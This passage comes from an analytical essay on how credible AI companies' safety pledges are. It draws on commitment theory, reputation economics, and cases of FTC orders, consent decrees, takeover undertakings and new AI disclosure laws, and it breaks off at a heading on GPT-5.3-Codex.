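| Tied hands | Later, and only if it backs down | Public commitments to test AI models | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |
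| Reducible | At once, but it recovers some or all of the cost by following through | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |

For three of the four kinds of cost, a low cost made the threat no more believable than no cost at all. Only the reducible cost, which worked like a refundable deposit, made it more believable at both levels. If companies are like countries in this respect, a company that offers a token penalty for breaking its pledge gains little credibility and may even lose some, since observers can see that it chose not to risk more.

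The ratings are safer to compare within a row than between rows. The four threats with a cost of zero had ratings from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone mattered more than most of the costs did. The experiments also measured what people believed, not what senders later did. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) found that sunk costs and tied hands also influenced members of Israel's parliament, but how much depended on each member's views on foreign policy.

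Real actions often mix these kinds of cost, as Slantchev argues about military moves. CSET's example of testing facilities shows this. Suppose a promised series of tests costs $100 million, including $80 million for a laboratory with no other use. Before building the laboratory, a company could save $100 million by dropping the tests. Afterwards it could save only $20 million. The laboratory may therefore make the pledge more credible than an equally large donation to safety research would, because it reduces the remaining cost of keeping the promise.

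### Reputation as a bond

Most AI pledges carry no formal penalty, so a company that breaks one mainly risks its reputation. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out when that risk is enough to make a firm keep its promises. They assumed that no court would enforce a promise and that managers placed no value on honesty. They also assumed that if a firm sold worse goods than promised, every customer would hear of it and permanently stop trusting the firm's promises.

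The threat of losing customers is not enough by itself to keep a firm honest. If competition has pushed the price down to what good quality costs to produce, a firm makes no profit on future sales beyond what it could earn elsewhere, so it can make a quick profit by cheating its customers and lose nothing when they leave. The firm keeps its promise only if customers pay enough above cost that the future profit it would lose is worth more than the profit from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare this extra payment to "protection money".

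Competing firms then spend this extra income on things that would be worthless if customers left, such as an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. Klein and Leffler compare this spending to collateral. A machine that another firm would buy at full price would not work as collateral. By the same reasoning, an AI company's data centres are poor collateral for its safety promises, because the company could rent them to someone else. Its reputation with hospitals or banks is better collateral, if they would leave over a broken pledge.

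When a company breaks a pledge, it risks the profit it expects to make later because people trust it. Revenue is a poor measure of that stake. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion, according to a company filing cited by Lévesque. Klein and Leffler note that a growing firm needs less of a premium to stay honest, since it has more future business to lose. That should help fast-growing AI companies keep their pledges, but only if customers choose them partly for their trustworthiness. If customers just want the most capable model, a company that breaks a safety pledge may lose little business. MacLeod, reviewing later research, finds that how well reputation works depends heavily on what is being sold.

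Reputation also fails to keep a firm honest when everyone knows which sale will be the last. The firm will cheat on that sale because it has no later business to lose. Customers realise this and refuse to pay extra on that sale, which removes the firm's reason to be honest on the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier sale. The promise can still hold if nobody knows which sale will be the last.

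### When breaking the pledge pays

These considerations fit into one rule. An unwilling company breaks its pledge when

*G* > *pL* + *R*

where *G* is what it gains by breaking the pledge, *p* is the chance that someone catches and penalises it, *L* is the penalty, and *R* is the value of the trust it would lose.

A hypothetical company earns an extra $200 million a year because people trust it. It discounts future money at 10% a year, so $110 million next year is worth $100 million now. Breaking its pledge would bring in $1 billion at once.

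1. If the company expects the trust to stay valuable indefinitely, *R* is $200 million divided by 0.10, or $2 billion. It keeps the pledge.
2. If the company expects the trust to matter for only two more years, *R* is $182 million for the first year plus $165 million for the second, or about $350 million. It breaks the pledge.

The dividing line is a horizon of a little over seven years. A company's horizon might be shorter because it is close to bankruptcy, or because it expects one AI developer to pull so far ahead that customers will soon have no real choice.

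The company may break its pledge even if it isn't sure that the contest will end soon. Suppose it sees a 10% chance each year that the contest will end, after which trust earns it nothing. *R* then falls from $2 billion to $900 million, and the company breaks the pledge. Its leaders' statements about how soon the contest will be settled are therefore evidence about how long the company will keep its promises.

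A $1 million fine would hardly change this calculation. Even if the company were certain to pay it, the cost of a breach on the two-year horizon would rise only from about $347 million to $348 million. At Anthropic's 2026 rate, $1 million is about twelve minutes' revenue. To deter the company with the two-year horizon, the expected penalty would have to exceed about $650 million. The penalty itself would then have to exceed about $1.3 billion if the chance of paying it were one in two, and $6.5 billion if it were one in ten.

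The figures for *R* assume that everyone learns of the breach. This assumption is reasonable if the company openly withdraws a policy, but not if it quietly skips an internal test. If outsiders have only a 30% chance of finding out, the expected loss of trust falls from $2 billion to $600 million, and even the company with the long horizon cheats.

Nobody outside a company can estimate these numbers precisely. Some ChatGPT users left for Claude when OpenAI took over the Pentagon work, so trust evidently has some value, but a few weeks of cancellations are weak evidence of how much profit a company would lose over years. The rule is more useful for showing what someone who trusts the pledge must assume. Anyone who expects an unwilling company to pass up $1 billion should be able to name what it would lose by breaking the pledge that would outweigh that gain.

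### Who would make the company pay

A penalty on paper may never reach the company. Five checks help to estimate how much of it would:

- Who has the power to enforce the pledge?
- Would they want to, and would they know about a breach?
- Could the company persuade them to waive it?
- Could the company amend the arrangement itself?
- Would the cost fall on the people who make the decision?

The right to sue is often not enough to make a pledge costly to break. Rogerson (1981) observes that a contract can be enforceable in law but not in practice, because going to court costs too much compared with what the winner would get. For example, a customer owed $50,000 won't spend $500,000 on lawyers to collect it.

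An enforcer may also hesitate because the penalty is too large. Schelling's example is a donor country that threatens to end all aid if the recipient misuses it. Ending the aid would hurt both countries, so the recipient doubts the threat. A threat to cut a little aid for each small misuse is more credible. Similarly, a government that depends on an AI company's models would be reluctant to ban them, but might well withhold a payment for each missing safety report.

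Whether an enforcer can tell that a company broke its pledge depends partly on how the company worded it. Schelling recommends attaching penalties to visible acts, such as carrying a weapon rather than using it. For an AI company, failing to publish a test report by a fixed date would be a visible act.

Vague wording makes a waiver easier to get. After a breach, the company wants to avoid the penalty and the enforcer may want to avoid a fight, so both have reason to look for a reading under which the company kept its pledge. The company may also offer the enforcer something in return for a waiver, as the seller could with the buyer's bet. Waivers are a particular danger when a regulator enforces the pledge but other people benefit from it, because the regulator can release the company without asking them.

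Companies can sometimes change the structure a pledge depends on. Lévesque recounts that OpenAI began as a non-profit, became a company with capped profits, and recently became a public benefit corporation. Anyone relying on the profit cap needed to know who could remove it.

The people who decide whether to break a pledge may not be the ones penalized for it. Shareholders, for example, bear most of a corporate fine. An executive who plans to leave in two years, and whose bonus depends on this year's product, has a two-year horizon even if the company's is much longer.

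The table applies the checks to four common arrangements. A bond here means money that a company deposits with an outsider and forfeits if it breaks the pledge.

| Arrangement | Who can enforce it? | Would they want to, and would they know? | How could the company escape? | Who bears the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter clause | Usually shareholders | Many of them gain from a breach, and they see little of the company's testing | A formal vote to change the charter | Mainly the company |
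| Trust that elects directors | The trustees | It depends on their independence and on what the company tells them | Amending the trust or influencing the choice of trustees, if its terms allow | Directors, who can lose their seats |
| Bond | Whoever holds the money | Yes, if the test is objective and they gain nothing by leniency | An agreement with the holder | Shareholders, unless managers put in their own money |
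| Staff who may resign | Each employee | Some know a great deal, but resigning costs them pay and perhaps shares | Persuading, paying or replacing them | The company and the staff who leave |

The main weakness of a charter clause is usually that the shareholders who could sue to enforce it may profit from the breach. A trust, such as Anthropic's, can give the decision about enforcement to people with less to gain, but they can act only on what they find out.

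A bond does well on most of the checks if it is large and the test for forfeiting it is clear. The recipient of the forfeited money also matters. The company can offer a customer or a rival a smaller sum for a release, but it has nobody to bargain with if the money goes to a charity that has no say in the matter.

Staff often have the best information about what a company is doing, and a company that loses its leading researchers can't easily replace them. But the strength of their threat to leave depends on who works there at the time. Google's employees had enough influence in 2018 to get a pledge on weapons and surveillance, but Google removed it seven years later.

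### An experiment with smokers

Economists have tested something close to a bond on individuals. For *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with a bank in the Philippines that approached 2,000 smokers and offered 781 of them, chosen at random, a savings account. Smokers who accepted could pay into the account for six months but not withdraw money, and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the deposits of those who passed and gave everyone else's to charity.

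Of the 781 smokers who received the offer, 83 (11%) signed up. They risked an average of about 550 pesos ($11), roughly a fifth of a month's income. Twelve months after the offer, when no money depended on the result, the bank gave everyone it could find a surprise test. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, in which 9% to 15% passed, depending on what one assumes about people who missed the test. That is a large improvement for such a small stake. Even so, 66% of the people who signed up failed the six-month test and lost their deposits.

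The size of the effect is a little suspicious. To raise the whole group's pass rate by 3.4 points only through the 11% who signed, the contract would have had to make nearly a third of them quit, but in the largest of the three recruitment waves, at most 24% of signers passed the twelve-month test. Giné and colleagues suggest the offer alone may have encouraged some people to quit without signing. Chance may also have inflated the estimate. Karlan was president of a company that sells commitment contracts, as the paper discloses.

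Signing was some evidence of willingness to quit. Among the signers, 74% had said beforehand that they would quit within six months, compared with 48% of those who turned the offer down. But customers also controlled how much they put at risk. Those who passed the six-month test had made 21 deposits on average, compared with 7 for those who failed. Many of those who failed seem to have stopped paying in when they saw that they would lose. A company whose bond builds up gradually could do the same, so an outsider should check whether the full amount is at stake from the start.

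The results apply only partly to companies. Most smokers who signed wanted to quit and were protecting themselves from later cravings, whereas a company under pressure may accept a penalty only to satisfy somebody else. The smokers also faced a cheap, objective test, and the bank that held their money had no reason to be lenient. Few AI safety pledges have a comparable test or enforcer. Smokers also risked their own deposits, while a company's managers mostly risk other people's money.

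However, a penalty may work better on companies in one respect. A smoker who intends to pass can still fail because of an addiction, whereas a company can have its finance department compare the cost of keeping the pledge with the cost of breaking it. A penalty that is clearly large enough should therefore be more reliable for companies.

### When binding is a mistake

An effective penalty also holds a company to a pledge that turns out to be a mistake. Suppose that, without a penalty, there is a 30% chance that a company will break its pledge for profit and do $1 billion of harm to others. A penalty that reduces that chance to 5% prevents $250 million of harm on average. But suppose there is also a 20% chance that new evidence will show the pledge to be a mistake, so that keeping it would do $1 billion of harm. The penalty would make the company keep a pledge it would otherwise drop, which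 adds $200 million of harm on average. Overall, the penalty still prevents $50 million of harm, but if the chance of such evidence were 30%, it would do more harm than good.

Schelling also warns that a company that binds itself where nobody can see it makes "a needless surrender of flexibility", because it gains no trust. He adds that if two sides bind themselves to incompatible positions, neither can give way. Fearon likewise found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but at a greater risk of war. Anthropic and the Defense Department were in something like the deadlock Schelling describes by the end of February 2026.

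A company can keep some flexibility by letting an independent body release it from a promise, publishing its reasons, and waiting several months before the change takes effect. It can also set an end date. These are all escape clauses, and Schelling warns that visible loopholes make a commitment less credible. But a company that wants out of its promise gains much less from a loophole if someone else decides when it can be used and the opportunity has passed by the time the change takes effect.

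A company may therefore have an honest reason to refuse a rigid penalty, so its answer to a narrower proposal is more informative. A company that objects to a permanent ban but accepts a one-year commitment, with an outside body deciding on exceptions, is probably worried that circumstances will change. It probably has other reasons if it rejects every version that gives someone else control.

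## How consent decrees and merger undertakings have fared

Companies should be more likely to keep consent decrees and official undertakings than most other pledges, because an authority approves the wording and can act against the company over a breach. If companies often break even these promises, an outsider should expect less of a policy on a company's website.

### Google, Twitter and Facebook under FTC orders

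The FTC polices deceptive business practices as well as challenging mergers. In 2011 and 2012, it put Google, Twitter and Facebook under long-running privacy and security orders. Each company had to stop misleading users about how it protected their information. Facebook also had to get users' express consent before sharing their data more widely than their settings allowed, according to the FTC's *Commission Order to Show Cause*.

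Such an order mainly raises the penalty for a second offence. Gray (2018) explains in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* that a company that misleads people about privacy for the first time almost never pays money unless those people lost money. Once the company is under an order, it can be fined for violating that order without any proof that consumers were harmed.

All three companies later paid a civil penalty. The FTC charged that Google told users of Apple's Safari browser that their default settings would keep it from tracking them for advertising, then bypassed those settings. Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts and, according to the FTC, let advertisers use them to target more than 140 million people.

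The case against Facebook was the most serious. Facebook let outside apps collect data about their users' friends, even when those friends had chosen stricter settings. The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook removed a warning about this from its main privacy page four months after the order became final. In 2014 Facebook announced it would end the practice, but the FTC alleged some apps were still getting friends' data in 2018.

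| Company | Order | When the alleged conduct took place | How it came to light | Penalty | Penalty as a share of a year's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2011 | Several months in 2011 and 2012 | A Stanford researcher found the tracking | $22.5 million (2012) | 0.06%, or about five hours' revenue |
| Twitter | March 2011 | 2013 to 2019 | Twitter disclosed it | $150 million (2022) | 3%, or about 11 days' revenue |
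| Facebook | August 2012 | December 2012 to at least June 2018 | Press reports about Cambridge Analytica led the FTC to reopen its investigation | $5 billion (2019) | 7%, or about 26 days' revenue |

The Google figure is based on the previous year's revenue of $37.9 billion, as given in TechRadar's *Google to fork over record $22.5 million in FTC Safari cookie case*. Facebook (2020) reported revenue of $70.7 billion for 2019, up 27% on the year before. Its operating profit fell only 4%, even with the penalty included in its costs.

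The penalties look different when compared with the gains from each breach instead of with revenue. Google's fine may well have exceeded what it earned from a few months of extra tracking on one browser. Jon Leibowitz, then the FTC's chairman, said that companies under an order would pay "many times" what compliance would have cost. His claim is harder to believe for Facebook, where access to friends' data helped attract app developers for years and the penalty came almost seven years after the order.

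Some of these breaches may have been unintentional. Twitter blamed a coding error, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk tries again to escape FTC audits of X data handling* (2026). Next TV's *Google Settles FTC Safari Complaint With Record Civil Penalty* reported Google's complaint that the FTC was relying on a 2009 help page that predated both the order and Apple's change to how its browser handled cookies. Google settled without admitting liability. Gray believes the FTC's privacy cases mostly come from things a company overlooked or failed to explain properly, and rarely from deliberate violations.

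A large penalty can't deter a breach that nobody in the company has noticed. A company that intends to keep its pledge can still break it by failing to tell its engineers what it promised. That excuse fits Facebook poorly, because the FTC alleged that when app developers broke Facebook's rules, the company's response often depended on whether it was making money from those developers.

### What the assessors missed

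To catch oversights, the FTC's orders required Google and Facebook to hire an independent assessor every two years to examine their privacy programmes. FTC officials described these reviews as audits that would make sure the companies kept their commitments.

In 2017 the accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook and found that its privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness". By then Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had harvested the data of 87 million Facebook users. EPIC (2018), a privacy group that had helped to bring about the original order, obtained the assessment through a freedom of information request. Emails that EPIC also obtained show that FTC staff had doubts about the 2015 assessment because PwC had not shown how Facebook dealt with the companies it acquired. They raised similar doubts about the 2017 assessment. The FTC therefore knew that its main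 source of information was incomplete, but it did not change the order.

Gray, who had been one of the FTC's staff contacts on the Google case, explains why an assessor could pass a company that was breaking its promises. Google and Facebook chose a type of review in which management states what controls it has and the assessor looks for evidence that they exist. Google's reviews covered seven points, such as whether it had a written privacy programme and staff who worked on it. An assessor could confirm all seven without tracing where any user data went.

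A security expert whom Gray quotes compares this kind of certificate to a high jump in which the athlete chooses the height of the bar. In another example from the paper, an assessor checking whether a company requires strong passwords may read its password policy, while an auditor would try to create an account with a weak password. Someone reading that an outside firm has "reviewed" an AI company's safety testing should find out whether the firm read documents or ran its own checks.

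The FTC rewrote the rules for Facebook in the 2019 settlement, which a court approved in 2020. The assessor must now gather its own evidence and may not rely mainly on management's claims. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg must certify compliance every quarter and faces personal penalties for a false certification. An independent committee of the board oversees privacy, and Zuckerberg can't dismiss the compliance officers who report to it.

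In 2023 the FTC accused Meta, formerly Facebook, of failing to comply fully with the 2020 order, citing gaps and weaknesses that the new kind of assessor had found. The American Action Forum, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, objected that the FTC was relying on the first of a series of reports, from 2021, when the programme was new. Meta replied that it had itself disclosed technical errors in its products, including its messaging app for children. It has also argued that a federal court, not the FTC, has jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

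A company with a strict assessor will look worse in reports than one with a lenient assessor, even if it behaves better. Meta's first report under the new order therefore does not show that its conduct worsened after PwC's favourable one. The disclosures by Twitter and Meta suggest that a company's own compliance staff may find more breaches than outside assessors do, although nobody can tell how many breaches the companies found but did not disclose.

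### Live Nation's promise not to retaliate

Researchers can check promises about tracking cookies because cookies leave detectable traces. Other promises are hard to check even for people who know exactly what happened.

In 2010 the Justice Department let Live Nation, the world's largest concert promoter, merge with the ticket seller Ticketmaster under a consent decree meant to keep competition in ticketing fair. The decree barred Live Nation from retaliating against venues that moved to another ticketing company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Live Nation settles with Justice Department, avoiding skirmish over ticketing practices* (2019). Ticketmaster also had to license its software to competitors.

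Suppose an arena drops Ticketmaster, and the next year Live Nation brings it 10 concerts instead of 20. Live Nation may be punishing the arena, or its artists may have preferred other cities, and no one can tell which from the number of concerts alone. The arena's managers may suspect punishment, but they still need the remaining 10 concerts, so they have good reason not to complain.

After an investigation, the Justice Department told a court in January 2020 that Live Nation had "repeatedly violated" its consent decree. The department still agreed to extend the decree, which Pollstar's *Mixed Messages*, an analysis in the concert trade press, found odd. IQ Magazine's *Live Nation-Ticketmaster consent decree extended* reports that Live Nation strenuously denied any violation. The court extended the decree by five and a half years and required Live Nation to pay enforcement costs, according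 to the Department of Justice's *Court Enters Judgment That Significantly Modifies and Extends Consent Decree*. The amended decree also added an independent monitor and a $1 million penalty for each violation.

The Justice Department abandoned this approach before the extension ran out. In May 2024 it sued Live Nation together with 39 states and the District of Columbia. It settled in March 2026, during the trial, but 33 states and the District carried on without it, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. On 15 April the jury found for them on every claim, deciding that Ticketmaster had illegally monopolised ticketing at major concert venues and that buyers had paid an average of $1.72 too much per ticket.

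The jury judged Live Nation under competition law and did not decide whether it had broken the decree. Some of the jury's findings, such as an illegal monopoly over large amphitheatres, concern markets other than ticketing. But the decree was meant to ensure fair competition in ticketing, and in the jury's view there was none. A company could have fully kept its promise and still produced that result. The verdict is not final, because Live Nation has asked the judge to overturn it or order a new trial.

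The Justice Department's 2026 settlement would extend the ban on retaliation for another eight years and leave Ticketmaster with Live Nation. It also contains terms that are much easier to check, which Houghton (2026), in *Live Nation Legal Tracker*, sets out:

- Ticketmaster's service fees at Live Nation's own amphitheatres may not exceed 15%.
- Outside promoters may sell up to half of their tickets there through rival platforms.
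- New exclusive ticketing contracts may last no longer than four years.
- Live Nation must sell 13 venues.

An arena can check the length of its contract without guessing at anyone's motives, but the National Independent Venue Association warned that the deal leaves Live Nation's main source of power intact. The Justice Department argues that the deal would free artists and venues much sooner than anything the states could win, according to Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*. The department has a point about speed, because the states want the court to separate Ticketmaster from Live Nation. A trial on that could begin in February 2027, and Houghton expects appeals to run into 2028.

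### Selling a business instead of promising to behave

Selling Ticketmaster would remove the need to watch for retaliation, because a promoter that doesn't own the company has no reason to punish a venue for leaving it. The best evidence on how sales compare with narrower remedies comes from a 2017 FTC study of the 89 merger orders the agency issued from 2006 to 2012.

For 50 of the orders, FTC staff interviewed the companies involved, their competitors and their customers, and judged whether competition had survived the merger or recovered within a few years. It had in more than 80% of cases. Every remedy succeeded when the merging companies sold a whole working business, compared with about 70% when they sold only selected assets, such as a factory or the rights to a product. A working business comes with staff, suppliers and customers, whereas the buyer of a factory has to find its own,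 sometimes with temporary help from the competitor that sold it.

The FTC was evaluating its own remedies, and the study is too small to separate the effect of a remedy's form from the difficulty of the case. Four of the 50 orders were for mergers between companies at different stages of a supply chain. The FTC relied more on rules of conduct in those cases, and its staff judged all four successful. Four cases are too few to establish much, but they are a reason not to conclude from Live Nation that conduct promises always fail.

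Most AI governance pledges have no equivalent of a sale, because a company can't sell its incentive to skip a safety test. It can hand over a decision to an outside body, and the FTC's results suggest asking whether that body would get everything it needs to do the job. A safety committee with a veto also needs staff and access to test results, much as the buyer of a factory needs workers.

### Enforcers that change their minds

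Every arrangement so far depends on an authority that wants to enforce it. Two presidential administrations treated the same alleged breach of Boeing's agreement with the Justice Department quite differently.

Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the US aviation regulator about the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors would drop the charge if Boeing met their conditions. The company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, and to strengthen its fraud-prevention programme over three years. The agreement relied on Boeing's own reports and required no independent monitor.

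Two days before Boeing's three-year agreement with the Justice Department ended, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. In May 2024 the department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run the anti-fraud programme it had promised. Boeing disputed the breach but then agreed to plead guilty and accept a monitor. In December Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal, partly because of how the government planned to choose the monitor.

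Under the Trump administration, the department decided not to prosecute. In a May 2025 agreement, Boeing promised to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion and to hire a compliance consultant in place of the monitor. O'Connor dismissed the case that November. He wrote that he did not think dismissal served the public interest, but that he had no authority to refuse it.

The agreement had some effect, since Boeing paid a great deal of money. But nobody could have worked out from its text in 2021 what a breach would lead to. Both the chance and the size of a penalty, which are part of the rule for when an unwilling company breaks its pledge, changed with the people in charge.

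Since 1994 the Justice Department has been able to sue police departments that routinely violate people's rights, and many cities have accepted consent decrees as a result. In May 2025 the department moved to drop the decrees it had negotiated with Louisville and Minneapolis, which no judge had yet approved. It also closed its investigations of six other police forces and retracted its findings about them.

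Research on earlier decrees suggests they did some good. Powell, Meitl and Worrall (2017), in *Police Consent Decrees and Section 1983 Civil Rights Litigation*, studied 23 jurisdictions and associated decrees with a fall of 23% to 36% in civil rights lawsuits. Goh (2020), in *Going Local*, linked decrees with court-appointed monitors to 29% fewer killings by police, a measure that is harder to hide or reclassify. Neither study could assign decrees at random, and the Justice Department tends to step in after an unusually bad period, so some improvement would probably have followed anyway. Still, the estimates are large enough that losing an enforcer does real harm.

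Minneapolis lost an enforcer but remained bound by a separate state-court agreement with Minnesota's human rights department. Live Nation likewise still faces the states that refused to settle. When more than one authority can enforce a promise, whoever made it has to persuade or outlast all of them to escape it. This is a point in favour of OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of two states.

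Companies do lobby the government over these settlements and orders. Live Nation disclosed in October 2026 that it had been in contact with the White House before its settlement, including a February call between President Trump and its chief executive, Michael Rapino. In June 2026 X, which had inherited Twitter's obligations, asked the FTC to cancel a 2022 order meant to last 20 years, or to end it in 2026. As the FTC (2026) summarised it, X argued that the company originally placed under the order no longer exists, that everyone responsible for the failures has left, and that compliance costs millions of dollars for no useful purpose. X Corp. (2026) also invoked the president's executive order on AI. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), senators objected that on this reasoning any company could escape oversight by changing its name.

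X's argument about staff has some merit, since new managers may be more willing to comply than the old ones, though they may also be less willing. A promise that expires when the people who made it leave would be worth little to anyone planning more than a few years ahead. X is also making its case to an agency that a president can now direct more easily. A 2026 Supreme Court ruling ended FTC commissioners' independence from presidential authority, according to Law360's *The End Of An 'Independent' FTC*.

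### Cadbury's factory and Arm's headcount

It would help to see companies make similar promises in binding and non-binding form. British takeovers come fairly close.

When the American food company Kraft was trying to buy the chocolate maker Cadbury in 2009, it said it believed it could keep open Cadbury's Somerdale factory near Bristol, which Cadbury had planned to close. Kraft won control on 2 February 2010 and confirmed a week later that the factory would close.

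The Takeover Panel, which regulates British takeovers, publicly criticised Kraft that May. It accepted that Kraft had sincerely believed what it said, but found that Kraft had no reasonable basis for the belief because it did not know the details of Cadbury's plans to move production to Poland. Workers could not enforce the promise because Kraft had worded it as something "we believe".

The Panel tightened its rules in 2011. It did so again in 2015, after Pfizer's failed bid for AstraZeneca raised the same worry about promises to keep research in Britain. A bidder now has to choose between two labels. A "post-offer intention statement" must be honest and reasonable when the bidder makes it, but the bidder may change course if it explains why. A "post-offer undertaking" is binding. The bidder has to state how long it lasts and list any exceptions, and the Panel can require an independent supervisor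 and go to court to enforce it.

The Japanese investment group SoftBank chose to make binding commitments when it bought Arm, a British chip designer, in September 2016. It undertook to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge and at least double Arm's British workforce within five years, and it had to report its progress to the Takeover Panel. The British workforce had roughly doubled by the time the undertakings expired in September 2021. In March 2022, Arm announced that it would cut up to 15% of its staff worldwide, with most of the losses in Britain and the United States.

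SoftBank's promise was also easier to keep, so the binding form may not explain the whole difference. SoftBank had bought Arm to expand it, whereas Kraft had offered to reverse a closure that was already well under way. SoftBank may have been willing to hire the engineers anyway. Even so, the binding form probably gave it a reason to check beforehand that it could meet the target, a check Kraft had failed to make, and made the target a number that anybody could compare with the payroll.

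The timing of the job cuts doesn't prove that SoftBank had been waiting for the deadline. The collapse of Arm's planned sale to Nvidia in February 2022 was a separate reason to save money. But anyone who had relied on the undertaking for a job in Cambridge was protected for only five years.

### How far the cases support a base rate

Most of these cases are famous because something went wrong. Suppose that 100 companies are under orders, 20 break them, and the authorities discover half of the breaches. The press reports the 10 discovered breaches but not the 80 companies that complied, so anyone who estimates the rate from the news will conclude that nearly every company breaks its orders, when the true figure is one in five. An authority that counts only its own enforcement cases will miss the other 10 breaches and put the rate too low, at one in ten.

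Most companies under orders are also there because they were caught breaking the rules, and a poor record may predict broken promises at internet companies as it did at industrial facilities. These cases are therefore too pessimistic a guide to companies with a clean history, though they overstate how reliable a pledge is when no authority can enforce it.

One way to avoid this problem is to choose the cases before looking at the results. Four big consumer platforms came under FTC privacy orders in 2011 and 2012, and three later paid penalties. The fourth was Myspace, then a fading social network, which the FTC never fined for a violation. Even if those four were a random sample, the 95% range for the underlying rate of violation would be about 19% to 99%, which rules out very little. The merger study has a much better list of cases, but it measured whether competition survived, and competition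 can decline even if a company keeps its promise, or survive even if the company breaks it.

The evidence supports a rough distinction between kinds of promise. When a company promises a defined act that outsiders can verify, such as selling a division or reaching a headcount by a fixed date, and an authority checks, 80% is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that it will keep the promise. When it makes an open-ended promise to refrain from something profitable, with one authority to enforce it, a guess of about 40% that it will get through ten years without a serious breach seems defensible, though nobody could prove that 25% or 60% was wrong. The period matters as much as the percentage, since the conduct for which Google, Twitter and Facebook paid penalties began within about two years of their orders, but Twitter's penalty came eleven years after its order.

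## When the law makes a voluntary promise enforceable

Live Nation and SoftBank made binding commitments because they wanted something from an authority. A company can also become liable for what it publishes voluntarily, if a law penalises misleading statements or departures from a published policy. AI companies increasingly face both kinds of law.

### Misleading the public

American consumer-protection law forbids businesses from misleading people, even in statements they had no duty to make. The FTC relied on the federal version against Google, Twitter and Facebook. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the attorney general can sue over a business practice that is likely to deceive the public, without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. Private groups can sue under the same law, but only if they have lost money or property.

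Under this kind of law, the tense of a sentence matters. If a company writes "we monitor every test" but doesn't do so, the statement is false when it is published. If it writes "we will monitor every test" and later changes its mind, it has broken a promise, but it has deceived people only if it never intended to keep that promise, which is hard to prove. A plain description of current practice may therefore expose a company to more liability than a firm promise about the future. Words like "robust" create very little liability because courts tend to treat them as sales talk.

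Companies can also create legal trouble for themselves by being frank about the dangers of AI, because plaintiffs can quote their warnings. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' warnings, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go very badly.

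### Misleading investors

Once a company sells shares to the public, investors can sue it too. In the United States, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over an important falsehood in the registration document without proving that the company intended to deceive them. For most other public statements, investors have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

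Companies sued over their public statements usually argue that the statements were only vague optimism. In 2017 a federal appeals court threw out a suit by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, which had publicised its ethics code while its chief executive was breaking it. The court treated the code as a set of aspirations, which nobody could prove false. In 2023 the same court let part of a case against Facebook go ahead, because the company had told investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data when Cambridge Analytica had already done so.

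A company preparing to sell shares has good reason to make general promises and specific warnings. According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint, Anthropic warned in its amended filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Securities law also does little to protect anyone except investors. Shareholders can recover only if they lost money, so if a company skips a safety test and profits from it, they have no claim until something goes wrong.

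### Laws that require a framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, and they can be fined for failing to follow it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks or about a company's compliance with its framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A company has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances (DLA Piper, 2025).

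New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and lawmakers based its final version largely on California's law. The European Union's Code of Practice, by contrast, is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under the Act since August 2026.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (Code of Practice) |
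|---|---|---|---|
| What must the company publish? | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same as in California | A summary of its framework where needed. The full text goes to the EU's AI Office. |
| What counts as a violation? | Failing to publish or report, making misleading statements, or departing from the framework | Includes failing to report and making false statements | Breaching the AI Act. Departing from the Code is evidence of a breach. |
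| What is the largest penalty? | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more |
| What if the framework changes? | The company must publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days | Much the same as in California | The company must give the AI Office the new version and explain what changed and why |

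The European penalty is the only one of these large enough to worry a leading developer. At the pace of its first nine months of 2026, Anthropic would take in about $44 billion in a year, so a 3% fine would be about $1.3 billion. California's maximum for one violation is less than a thousandth of that. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed the bill by, among other changes, lowering the maximum penalty from $10 million and adding the good-faith defence.

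The duty to justify revisions is also weaker than it looks. Zhu points out that SB 53 doesn't define "material modification". Companies also have 30 days to publish a revision, so a company could weaken a rule, release a model under the weaker version, and publish the new text a few weeks later.

The largest gap in these American laws is that they leave most of a framework's content to the company. California's *SB 53* requires a developer to describe how it approaches a list of topics, such as applying national standards, but sets no minimum for how cautious that approach must be. A company can therefore comply by making weak commitments and keeping them.

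### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

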